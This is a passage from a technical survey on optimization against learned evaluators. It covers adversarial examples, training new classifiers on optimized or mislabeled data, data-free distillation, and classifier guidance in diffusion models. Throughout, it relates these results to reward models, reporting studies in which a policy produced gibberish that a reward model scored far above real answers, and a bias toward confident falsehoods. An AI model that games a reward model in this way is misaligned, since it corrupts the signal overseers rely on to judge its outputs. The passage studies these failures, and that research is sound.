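This representation changes which direction is steepest, but it doesn't exclude any images, because the finest component alone could produce any image, including noise. For example, a row of four pixels might have two components, one shared number added to all four pixels and a separate number for each. If the score's gradient with respect to the pixels is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, a step of size 1 adds 1 to each separate number and 4 to the shared one, so every pixel rises by 5. If the gradient is $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the effects on the shared number cancel, and each pixel moves by only 1. A climb on raw pixels would grow both patterns at the same rate. With the shared number, the broad pattern grows five times as fast, and it dominates the picture if the climb stops early enough. Fort and Whitaker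 stopped after 100 steps.

Natural images have a similar bias toward broad patterns. Their power falls off roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, and the generated pictures had the same profile.

At each step, the method also averages the gradient over 32 copies of the picture, each randomly shifted and with added noise. A fine pattern that works only when it lines up with particular pixels gains little from this averaging. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) explains such alterations as another prior, which is that a slightly altered picture of a bird should still show a bird. In Fort and Whitaker's comparison, optimizing raw pixels directly produced adversarial noise. Adding the altered copies and averaging over three CLIP models produced some structure, and only the full method produced coherent pictures.

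The evidence has limits. Fort and Whitaker judged the pictures mostly by eye, some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason, and they have no complete theory of why the method avoids adversarial patterns. To discourage pictures that spelled out the caption's content in words, they also had to subtract part of the score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". A picture of a written word can look natural, so the prior didn't rule it out, and people had to notice the problem and correct for it.

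The same problem arises with text. A language model used as a prior can exclude gibberish but can still allow confident falsehoods, because they are fluent too.

### Blind spots as oversized regions

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks assign far too large a region of inputs to each concept, a mismatch with people that they call exponential misalignment. They define a network's region for "cat" as all the images that it labels "cat" with a probability above 0.9. To sample the region, they start from random noise, climb the gradient of the log-probability, and stop when the image crosses the threshold. They then estimate how many independent directions the samples vary in, using the *participation ratio*

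$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. If all the variance lies in one direction, $d$ is 1. If it is spread equally over all $D$ directions, $d$ is $D$.

For small photographs with 3,072 numbers each, natural pictures of one class had a dimension of about 10, while the region a standard network assigns to that class had a dimension of about 3,060. For larger photographs with 150,528 numbers each, the figures were about 20 and over 130,000. A region that extends in so many directions passes close to almost every image, so a photograph of a dog will have images nearby that the network confidently labels "cat".

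In tests on 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had regions that had fewer dimensions and lay further from random images. But even in the most resistant networks, the regions averaged about 250 dimensions. Recognizable horses, dogs and deer appeared only in a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes.

The estimates partly reflect the sampling method. Noise varies in every direction, and a climb that stops at the threshold preserves most of that variation. Samples made with Fort and Whitaker's method would presumably vary in far fewer directions, even for the same network. The measurement is good evidence that the region comes close to most noise images, but it doesn't show what share of all images the region contains. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that attacks get easier as the number of input dimensions grows, but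 also that key assumptions of the existing geometric theories fail in practice, so geometry may not be the whole explanation.

This account fits the gibberish result, in which a reward model accepts text that no person would. The low scores of random tokens are also consistent with it, because a high-scoring region can pass near most inputs while containing few of them. But Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the region's size, and Salvatore and colleagues only suggest that language works the same way. For images, the account explains why a prior is needed, because natural pictures make up a tiny part of the region and an unguided climb will almost never reach them. It doesn't explain why the multi-resolution form does reach them.

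### Blind spots as overlapping features

A second account starts from how networks store information. *Superposition* means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with each direction of length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

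The second term is interference from other features. Suppose "cat" has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 100 unrelated features. If a photograph of a car activates three of them at a strength of 0.2, the interference is only 0.03. An attack that activates all 100 at that strength produces interference of 1.0, as much as a real cat would contribute by activating "cat" at a strength of 1.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial examples in small networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes this reduction to networks dropping features that small perturbations can disrupt, which leaves fewer features to store. Researchers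 disagree about whether using such features is a mistake. In a standard image classifier, Gorton and Lewis found that images altered by projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as clean images did.

Stevinson and colleagues built networks simple enough to calculate the best attack from the overlaps between features. The attacks they found by projected gradient descent pointed close to the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When they gave a network enough room to store every feature separately, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The evidence was weaker in image classifiers. The overlaps predicted attacks well when the researchers forced ten classes through two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly with ten dimensions (0.16). Strong penalties on large weights restored the correlation without a forced bottleneck.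 The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

In the simple networks, attacks on one network also worked on another 98% of the time when correlations in the training data had forced both to arrange their features the same way. With uncorrelated data, the rate was 5%. A second evaluator trained on similar data may therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks as the first, which would make it a weak source of outside labels.

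Zhang and colleagues' gibberish looks like what this account predicts, since it combines fragments that would never occur together in ordinary text. The late jump in reward could be interference passing a threshold, or it could be a by-product of training, because the search was rewarded only for complete outputs. Telling which would require counting the active features inside the reward model, but Zhang and colleagues used only its scores. The account may also explain why Fort and Whitaker's method benefits from shifts and noise, which should disrupt a sum of many small effects more than one strong feature. Nobody has yet compared the features active in Fort and Whitaker's pictures with those active in CLIP's noise images.

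Reward models can learn a preference for confident prose from people's own bias against hedging, so neither account is needed to explain it. A network whose features don't overlap and whose regions are the size of a person's could still learn it.

### Why the effect of retraining remains open

None of these experiments trains an evaluator on optimized examples that the evaluator itself labeled. Adversarial training adds such examples to the training data, but with correct labels. Zhang and colleagues kept the reward model frozen and trained only the model that wrote the gibberish.

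The size of a blind spot doesn't determine how much damage retraining would do. On the top-ranked model, gibberish from the second search scored an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Because that lead is so large, a self-label would hardly change the same reward model, just as it hardly changed the confident toy evaluator. The label would push a new evaluator much harder toward preferring the gibberish if that evaluator started with equal scores for both texts. The new evaluator might learn to reward only that kind of gibberish, or its scores for ordinary text might change too, and experiments on a fixed evaluator can't show which would happen.

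## Experiments that train a fresh classifier on optimized examples

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used a classifier's gradient to push photographs toward target classes, labeled each photograph with its target class, and trained a new classifier on the results. People would call most or all of these labels wrong, but the new classifier did well on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

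### The random-target and fixed-target datasets

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck:

1. Train a standard classifier $C$ on the ordinary training pictures.
2. For each training picture $x$, choose a target class $t$.
3. Run 100 steps of projected gradient descent toward $t$, which approximately solves

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} L_C(x', t)$$

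4. Record the altered picture with the label $t$.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered pictures alone, and test it on ordinary ones.

The limit $\epsilon = 0.5$ applies to the length (L2 norm) of the whole change. If the change is spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 numbers, each number can move by about 2.3 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, which people can hardly see. The procedure matches the first three steps of the loop, because the label is the class the first classifier predicts for the altered picture.

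In the random-target dataset, $t$ is equally likely to be any class, so the visible content of a picture is almost useless for predicting its label. In the fixed-target dataset, $t$ is always the next class on the list, so every cat has the label "deer" and every dog has the label "frog". This is the stricter test because the visible content predicts the label perfectly, and a classifier that relies on it will get every ordinary picture wrong.

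| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gets 10% on CIFAR-10, so 43.7% is far too high to be luck. Restricted ImageNet sorts larger photographs into nine broad groups. Its figures are harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of its 203 underlying categories. If the test set keeps those proportions, answering "dog" every time would get 58%.

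### Useful features that people don't see

Ilyas and colleagues explain the result with two definitions. Suppose there are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a feature $f$ is any number computed from the picture. The feature is *useful* if it correlates with the correct label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is *robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that the limit allows:

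$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is *non-robust*. It helps on ordinary pictures, but an attack can reverse it.

For example, suppose a "shape" feature is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, a faint "texture" feature is 0.05 for dogs and −0.05 for cats, and an attack can move each feature by 0.1. Pushing a cat toward "dog" gives it a shape of −0.9 and a texture of 0.05. In the fixed-target dataset, every picture labeled "dog" has these values. Two rules then fit the training data perfectly: "negative shape means dog" and "positive texture means dog". An ordinary dog has a shape of 1 and a texture of 0.05, so the first rule misclassifies it and the second classifies it correctly.

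The new CIFAR-10 classifier seems to have learned more of the second kind of rule. It gave the correct class for 43.7% of ordinary test pictures. For another 16.2%, it gave the next class on the list, which is the answer it would give if it had learned to rely on the visible content.

As a comparison, the researchers also built the fixed-target dataset with an adversarially trained classifier. Small changes don't alter that classifier's predictions, so it didn't classify the modified pictures as $t$, and they were simply mislabeled. The new classifier trained on them gave the correct class only 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5%. Training on wrong labels therefore does the expected damage when the climb fails to add features that support those labels.

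This experiment also shows why held-out optimized examples are a poor check on the loop. Ilyas and colleagues reported accuracy at the end of training rather than at its best point, because any validation set would have come from the same altered data. Accuracy on such a set measures how often the new classifier agrees with the old one's labels and doesn't predict accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Perturbations that don't transfer

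An optimized example *transfers* if a separately trained evaluator also puts it in the target class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built examples that fool one classifier and almost never transfer. He trained ten more classifiers $f_i$ for the same task and minimized

$$L(f, x', t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x', y)\big]$$

The first term pushes the target classifier $f$ toward the wrong class $t$, and the second keeps the other ten classifiers on the correct class $y$. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these examples and with examples made by ordinary projected gradient descent. The L∞ attacks limit the change to each pixel value, and the L2 attacks limit the overall change to the image.

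| Perturbation | Transfer to a new classifier | New classifier's accuracy, true labels | New classifier's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Built not to transfer, L∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Built not to transfer, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With ordinary perturbations, the new classifier learned both the features the classifiers share and the wrong label. In the L∞ case, the wrong label had the larger effect. With perturbations built not to transfer, almost all of the effect came from the wrong label, and the results resembled those from the adversarially trained source.

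All four attacks fooled the original classifier at least 98.6% of the time, but their examples had very different effects on the next classifier. Someone running the loop therefore couldn't tell from high scores alone which kind of example they were producing.

The contrast may slightly exaggerate the difference. Nakkiran's second term removes shared features of the target class, but it also rewards changes that make the picture a clearer example of its original class, and those changes then get the wrong label too.

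In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that Nakkiran had found real "bugs", meaning errors that don't reflect useful patterns in the data, and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also argued that if ordinary attacks added only a trace of useful features, their new classifier would mostly have learned the shifted labels, and it hadn't (43.7% against 16.2%). But Nakkiran's L∞ replication did favor the shifted labels, so that argument depends on the attack.

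Both sides agree that transfer matters. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the same fixed-target data, and the designs that learned more from it were fooled more often by the original adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues added Nakkiran's dataset to this comparison and found that it fit the trend. Transfer is a quick test of whether an optimized example carries features that another network can learn, because it only requires scoring the example with a second evaluator. The test doesn't show that those features are correct, since evaluators trained on similar data can share errors.

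Overfitting causes some errors that don't reflect the data. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 pictures that were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier could have withstood changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But the network fit the wrong labels, and changes of 0.01 then flipped its answer on nearly every test picture. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier. Reward models may have similar errors, because they also train on noisy labels: people often disagree about which answer is better.

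### Correct labels on altered pictures

Nakkiran points out that the fixed-target result also applies when someone pushes each training picture toward the next class but keeps its correct label. This is the same experiment with the classes renamed, so a new classifier will label ordinary pictures as the previous class (cats as birds, for example) 43.7% of the time, even though every label in its training data was correct.

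In the dog-and-cat example, a cat with a dog's texture is correctly labeled "cat", so a classifier that learns from texture will call ordinary dogs cats. Outside labels may therefore not be enough to protect a new evaluator trained only on optimized examples. Adversarial training avoids this because it keeps generating new attacks against the network being trained, so a texture that attacks can reverse stops being a reliable clue.

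### Leakage of visible features

The random-target result has a weakness that the fixed-target result doesn't. In the dog-and-cat example, random labels start out unrelated to shape. But the attack moves shape by 0.1 toward the label, so pictures labeled "dog" end up with an average shape of 0.1. A new classifier could learn shape, the ordinary, robust feature, from this small correlation.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage. He trained a linear classifier on only ten linear features, which small changes provably can't overturn, and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. It scored 23.5% after training on the random-target data and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target data. The 23.5% is a lower bound on the leakage, because nonlinear robust features might leak more. The 6.81% is below chance, so robust features can't explain the fixed-target result. (Goh gives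 the full random-target accuracy as 88%, while Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3%.) Ilyas and colleagues also found a sign of leakage. Random-target data from the adversarially trained source should have taught almost nothing, but training on it still gave 25.2% accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that this concern was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-target dataset. The leakage is mildly encouraging for the loop, since even a very small climb can pass on features that people would recognize.

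### Learning from wrong labels alone

The perturbations may not be necessary. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 for two passes, to a test accuracy of 63.1%. He used it to label the training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new classifier trained on these unaltered pictures with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

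In another test, a network that recognized handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy labeled pictures of clothing, so a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on these labeled pictures recognized 91.04% of real digits.

Wallace calls this *distillation*, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one. The wrong labels contain information about how the first model decides. If the first model calls a horse on a green background a frog, a new model can learn that green suggests frogs, which is often true. On this view, the gradient that Ilyas and colleagues used is just one way to produce informative mistakes.

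Engstrom and colleagues replied that feature distillation was their own hypothesis, and that it could work only if the features were useful. They also argued that having many of a model's labels isn't enough to recover the model. Nakkiran's examples all had labels that matched the first classifier's predictions, yet the new classifier learned nothing useful from them. Their argument seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from Wallace's result about optimized examples. Natural pictures activate the features that a classifier normally relies on, whereas a search can find inputs that produce the same prediction in an unusual way.

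### Theorems about learning from perturbations

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove when a new network copies the old one's decisions. They assume two classes, a network with one trainable hidden layer, unlimited training time, and training pictures $x_n$ that are nearly at right angles to one another. An earlier theorem then says that the old network decides by the sign of a linear function:

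$$F(z) = \sum_n \lambda_n\, y_n\, (x_n \cdot z), \qquad \lambda_n > 0$$

The input gradient of $F$ is $\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$, a weighted sum of all the training pictures that adds one class and subtracts the other. Let $v$ be this sum scaled to length 1. An attack toward the target label $t_n$ adds $\epsilon\, t_n v$ to the picture, so the perturbation summarizes the whole training set even though it looks like noise.

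The new network trains on $x_n + \epsilon t_n v$ with the label $t_n$. If it also gets nearly perpendicular examples, its decision is the sign of a similar sum with its own positive weights $\mu_n$:

$$\sum_n \mu_n t_n (x_n + \epsilon t_n v)\cdot z = \sum_n \mu_n t_n (x_n \cdot z) + \epsilon\, (v \cdot z) \sum_n \mu_n$$

In the second term, $t_n$ appears once as the label and once as the direction of the perturbation, and $t_n^2 = 1$. The perturbations therefore all add up, and $v \cdot z$ has the same sign as $F(z)$. With random targets, the mislabeled pictures in the first term partly cancel. As the number of pictures and dimensions grows, the second term outweighs the first, and the new network classifies most inputs the same way as the old one.

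The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training pictures but don't weakly resemble many others. For instance, if the input is itself a training picture, its wrong label can outweigh all the perturbations. The theorem has no such exceptions if the researchers add the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs. With enough noise samples in enough dimensions, the two networks agree on any given input with probability at least 99.99%.

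Their experiments only partly match this. With artificial data, classifiers trained on perturbed noise approached perfect accuracy. On real image datasets with L2 attacks, classifiers trained on perturbed noise reached 27.9% accuracy on handwritten digits and 10.2%, about chance, on CIFAR-10. Training on perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs gave 77.1% with random targets and 42.8% with fixed ones. Attacks that changed only a few pixels still gave 54.9% with random targets.

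The theorem relies on strict assumptions. For $N$ pictures with $d$ numbers each, it covers perturbations whose length is on the order of $\sqrt{d/N}$, while typical attacks are on the order of $\sqrt{d}$. With 50,000 pictures, typical attacks are about 220 times larger, ignoring constants. The result about agreement also requires random targets. When every label flips, the first term doesn't cancel, and the analysis requires a further assumption about which features classifiers use.

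In a second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), they drop the condition on the training pictures and allow ordinary one-step gradient attacks of any size. In exchange, they assume a network so wide that its hidden weights hardly move during training. For the simplest loss, the perturbation on picture $x_n$ points in the direction of

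$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_k y_k\, \Phi(x_n, x_k)\, x_k + \xi_n$$

where $T$ is the training time, $\Phi$ gives more weight to training pictures that resemble $x_n$, and $\xi_n$ is a remainder. The remainder matters less as the training time and the number of dimensions grow.

The new network then provably agrees with the old one on an input $z$ if $z$ is far enough from simplified versions of both networks' decision boundaries and those simplified boundaries put it on the same side. The same-side condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. It holds when $z$ consistently resembles one class more than the other, but it can fail when the evidence is mixed. The networks may therefore disagree on borderline inputs, where a second opinion would often be most valuable.

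Both papers show that the new classifier agrees with the old one, but they don't show that it is correct. If the old classifier accepts false answers written in a confident tone, a new one that copies it will too. The error would then persist from one round to the next without growing.

### When a teacher synthesizes the whole training set

Engineers deliberately use a similar procedure, called *data-free distillation*, when they have a trained network (the "teacher") but lack its training data, often for privacy reasons. They use the teacher to synthesize and label pictures, then train a new "student" network on them. The labels are usually soft. Training the teacher on its own soft labels would leave it unchanged, but a student that starts with random weights can learn from them.

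The best-known method is DeepInversion, from Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels to minimize

$$L(\hat{x}, y) + R(\hat{x})$$

where $L$ is the teacher's loss for a chosen class $y$ and $R$ contains the priors. Yin and colleagues added the parts of $R$ one at a time and trained a student on CIFAR-10 images each time:

| What the synthesis optimizes | Student's accuracy (teacher 92.34%) | Student's accuracy (teacher 95.42%) |
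|---|---|---|
| The teacher's classification loss alone | 13.55% | 13.61% |
| + smooth images with limited pixel values | 36.59% | 29.98% |
| + typical activations inside the teacher | 84.16% | 91.43% |
| + disagreement between teacher and student | 90.78% | 93.26% |

Climbing the teacher's score with no prior taught the student almost nothing. The largest gain came from the third row, which uses a record that the teacher keeps of its real training data. Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which store the average $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ of the activations in each layer $l$. DeepInversion penalizes synthetic images whose own statistics differ:

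$$R_{\text{feature}} = \sum_l \|\mu_l(\hat{x}) - \mu_l\| + \sum_l \|\sigma_l^2(\hat{x}) - \sigma_l^2\|$$

The method needs no photographs, but it still uses information from them that the teacher's score alone doesn't supply. In the last row, the synthesis favors images that the teacher classifies easily and the student doesn't, which adds variety.

The priors also improved transfer to other networks. Yin and colleagues synthesized larger images with one network and tested four others on them. The other networks correctly classified 6.7% to 28.0% of the images made with only the smoothness prior, and 80.1% to 94.4% of those made with DeepInversion. As in Nakkiran's experiment, the images that worked well for training a new network were also the ones that other networks could classify correctly.

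On ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the teacher's accuracy was 77.26%, and a student of the same design reached 73.8% after 250 passes through the synthetic images. With 90 passes the student reached 68.0%, compared with 72.3% for a student trained on everyday photographs from another dataset and 76.1% for one trained on a sample of ImageNet. These students all learned from the teacher, so most of the drop in accuracy seems to come from the synthetic images rather than the teacher's labels.

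Later work has mostly improved the priors or relaxed what the method needs from the teacher:

- *Large-Scale Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for ImageNet via Multi-Resolution Data Generation* (2024) generates images at several resolutions, to capture both coarse and fine features.
- *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025) uses a pretrained image generator as the prior. The resulting images taught students better than the generator's own unguided output did.
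- *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) needs only the teacher's output scores, with no access to its weights.

Images can train a classifier without looking real. *Post-Pruning Accuracy Recovery via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes DeepInversion's images as "dream-like" textures that still transfer knowledge. In *Close Shortcut Wins Long*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a generator whose CIFAR-10 images score 288 on a common measure of distance from real photographs, where good image generators score below 10. The student trained on these images reached 92.70% accuracy, slightly above the teacher's 92.25%. But the student had a stronger design than the teacher, and the same design reached 95.20% when trained on real data.

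On ImageNet, their student reached 69.34% accuracy with a 75.45% teacher. They compare this with 68.00% for DeepInversion, a figure that matches DeepInversion's result from its shorter training. Its longer training reached 73.8%, though with a better teacher, so it is unclear how much the newer methods have improved on DeepInversion at this scale.

Lyu and colleagues also found something closer to amplification of bias. The teacher stayed frozen throughout training and was better at some classes than others. The generator produced fairly clear images for the favored classes and abstract noise for the weak ones. The difference between the classes' frequency patterns grew from epoch 30 to epoch 290, and the researchers conclude that the process reinforces the generator's bias. They measured this in the images, so it doesn't show that the student's errors grew in the same way.

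### What carries over to reward models

A reward model is also a network that learned from human labels, so a fresh one could plausibly inherit another's knowledge and errors through optimized text. The toy evaluator from earlier, with weights of 2 on accuracy and 1 on confidence, shows that what the new model learns depends on which features the climb can change. Suppose a developer trains a new linear reward model, with weights starting at zero, on pairs that compare each answer before and after its climb. If both features changed freely, the difference is $(1.2, 0.6)$, and the new weights keep the old 2-to-1 ratio. If only the tone changed, the difference is $(0, 5)$, and the new model puts all its weight on confidence.

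Training a new reward model from scratch makes the error much worse in this case, because the model has no earlier training on accuracy to limit the error. Adding the original human comparisons to the training data would restore some weight on accuracy.

A linear reward model trained on the before-and-after pairs learns only from the difference between the two answers. This resembles a case in the second paper by Kumano and colleagues, in which the new network trains on the perturbations alone. Real reward models aren't linear, but the comparison suggests that pairs may pass on an old reward model's preferences quite efficiently.

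Other parts of the image results apply less well to reward models. In CIFAR-10, a "useful" feature predicts what a picture shows, which people rarely disagree about. For a reward model, a useful feature predicts which answer people prefer, and a confident tone may do that. If it does, examples that pass on useful features would also pass on the bias toward confident answers.

The class labels in these experiments also provide contrast, because the classifier trains on pictures labeled "cat" alongside pictures from nine other classes. A loop that produces examples labeled "good" lacks this contrast unless it also supplies rejected answers.

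DeepInversion's most important prior is also unavailable for language models, because they generally normalize each input separately and don't store averages from their training data. The usual substitute is a language model's likelihood, which doesn't rule out fluent falsehoods. When no prior is used, the closest textual match for the optimized noise in the first row of the DeepInversion table is Zhang and colleagues' gibberish. If the comparison holds, a reward model trained only on such text would learn very little about ordinary answers.

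Nearly all of these experiments also stop after one generation. Wallace's new classifier fell from 63.1% to 49.7%, and DeepInversion's ImageNet student fell from 77.26% to 73.8%, but neither then labeled data for a successor. Over several generations, the losses might add up or level off.

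## Image generators steered by an evaluator's gradient

An image generator is a stronger prior than DeepInversion's penalties because it has learned what pictures look like from a huge collection of them. Researchers steer generators with the gradients of classifiers and reward models, and some also train the generators on those gradients or on the resulting pictures.

### Classifier guidance

Many image generators are *diffusion models*. To train one, developers mix pictures with varying amounts of random noise and teach a network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and use the network to remove a little at each step, often for 50 to 250 steps. The network's prediction at each step also estimates $\nabla \log p(x_t)$, the direction in which the noisy picture $x_t$ would become more probable given the training data.

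Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a classifier to steer this process toward a chosen class $y$, such as "corgi". Bayes' rule says that

$$p(x_t \mid y) = \frac{p(x_t)\,p(y \mid x_t)}{p(y)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and $p(y)$ drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the picture:

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

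The generator supplies $\nabla \log p(x_t)$. The other term is the input gradient of a classifier, which Dhariwal and Nichol trained on noisy pictures so that it would work at every step. They multiply this gradient by a scale $s$. If the generator would draw the next picture from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$, *classifier guidance* moves the mean to

$$\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

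Each step therefore climbs the classifier's score a little, while the generator keeps pulling the picture toward natural images.

With perfect models, the correct scale would be $s = 1$. Dhariwal and Nichol tried this on a generator trained without class labels, using the classifier to steer it toward corgis. The classifier gave the finished pictures a probability of around 50% of being corgis, which was too high, since they visibly didn't look like corgis. At $s = 10$, the probabilities rose to nearly 100% and the pictures did look like corgis, so in this case following the gradient more strongly improved the pictures as well as their scores.

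A larger scale also reduces variety. Multiplying the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$ by $s$ is the same as raising the probability to the power $s$. Suppose the generator is equally likely to make two pictures, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. At $s = 1$ the clearer picture becomes 1.5 times as likely as the other, and at $s = 10$ it becomes about 58 times as likely. (This is approximate, because the power rule doesn't carry over exactly to noisy pictures.)

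Dhariwal and Nichol measured this trade-off on 256×256 ImageNet pictures. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the range of generated ones. FID measures the distance between the two sets of pictures, so lower is better.

| Generator | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
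| Trained without class labels | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without class labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without class labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with class labels | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with class labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with class labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the generator trained with class labels, precision kept rising with the scale, but FID was worse at a scale of 10 than at 1 because the images had lost so much variety.

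### Guidance as an adversarial attack

Guidance follows a classifier's input gradient, as adversarial attacks such as projected gradient descent do. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) pointed out that guidance can therefore be seen as an adversarial attack on the classifier. This matters for measuring image quality because two common metrics rely on an image classifier, Inception. FID compares pictures by Inception's internal features, and the Inception score rewards pictures that Inception assigns confidently to one class. Adversarial examples often transfer from one classifier to another, so guided pictures might do well on both metrics partly because they fool Inception too.

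Ho and Salimans tested whether guidance could work without a classifier. They trained a single network to predict noise both with and without the class label $c$, by leaving out the label in a random 10% to 50% of training examples. When generating a picture, they combined the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

The difference between the predictions is the effect of the label, which $w$ amplifies. On 128×128 ImageNet pictures, a small amount of this guidance ($w = 0.3$) improved FID from 7.27 to 2.43, compared with Dhariwal and Nichol's 2.97. Stronger guidance ($w = 4$) raised the Inception score from 82 to 421 but worsened FID to 21.53, and strongly guided pictures had saturated colors.

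So guidance can improve classifier-based metrics without following a classifier's gradient. This makes the adversarial explanation less necessary, but it doesn't show how much of classifier guidance's gain was adversarial, since two methods can get similar numbers for different reasons. Ho and Salimans relied on the same classifier-based metrics and didn't ask people to rate the pictures.

Their method still contains something like an evaluator. By Bayes' rule, $p(c \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$, so if both predictions were exact, their difference would be the gradient of a classifier built from the generator. Real networks' predictions aren't exact, so the difference may not be the gradient of any classifier. But if the generator has learned a false association with a class, $w$ could exaggerate that too.

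### Guiding classifiers that resist attack

A classifier can be accurate and still have a useless input gradient. For example, adding a ripple of height 0.001 and wavelength 0.0001 to a score changes the score by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 63. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a proof that one can alter a classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or training loss.

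They therefore guided Dhariwal and Nichol's generator with an adversarially trained classifier. During training, they attacked each noisy picture with up to seven gradient steps, stopping as soon as the classifier gave a wrong answer. Adversarial training uses correct labels, so this classifier had received outside labels on examples optimized against it.

The standard metrics changed only slightly. FID went from 2.97 to 2.85, precision rose from 0.78 to 0.82 and recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56. People noticed more of a difference. Kawar and colleagues generated 200 pairs of pictures, each from the same class and starting noise, and asked people which picture was more realistic and closer to the description. In 61.5% of pairs, most raters who chose a side preferred the robust classifier's picture, and in 31.5% most preferred the ordinary classifier's. The gap was narrower across all 5,018 individual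 answers, where 40.4% favored the robust classifier and 32.4% the ordinary one. In the remaining answers, raters saw no difference.

The ordinary classifier's gradient therefore probably made pictures somewhat worse in ways that barely affected FID. The survey didn't include unguided pictures, so it doesn't show whether people prefer ordinary guidance to none.

The problem is worse with a classifier that was not trained on noisy pictures. Developers can use one by estimating the finished picture from the noisy one and then classifying the estimate. Shen, Jiang and colleagues, in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, guided a generator this way toward the class "indigo bird". The generator's prior did not always keep the climb away from pictures that the classifier misjudges. In one failed run, the classifier's loss fell to about the level of real photographs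 of indigo birds, although the picture contained no such bird.

Shen and colleagues explain why training on noise helps. If a loss never exceeds $C$, averaging it over random noise of size $\sigma$ smooths out steep ripples and limits its slope to about $0.8\,C/\sigma$. For a classifier without such training, they average the gradient over several randomly shifted, resized or recolored copies of the estimated picture, much as Fort and Whitaker did without a generator. With ten kinds of alteration, the target's color and shape began to appear in the gradients.

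### Training the generator on the evaluator's gradient

Guidance leaves the generator's weights alone, so developers have to repeat it for every picture. They can instead use the evaluator's gradient to change the generator. If the generator with weights $\theta$ turns starting noise and a prompt into a picture $x$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x) = \Big(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_x\, r(x)$$

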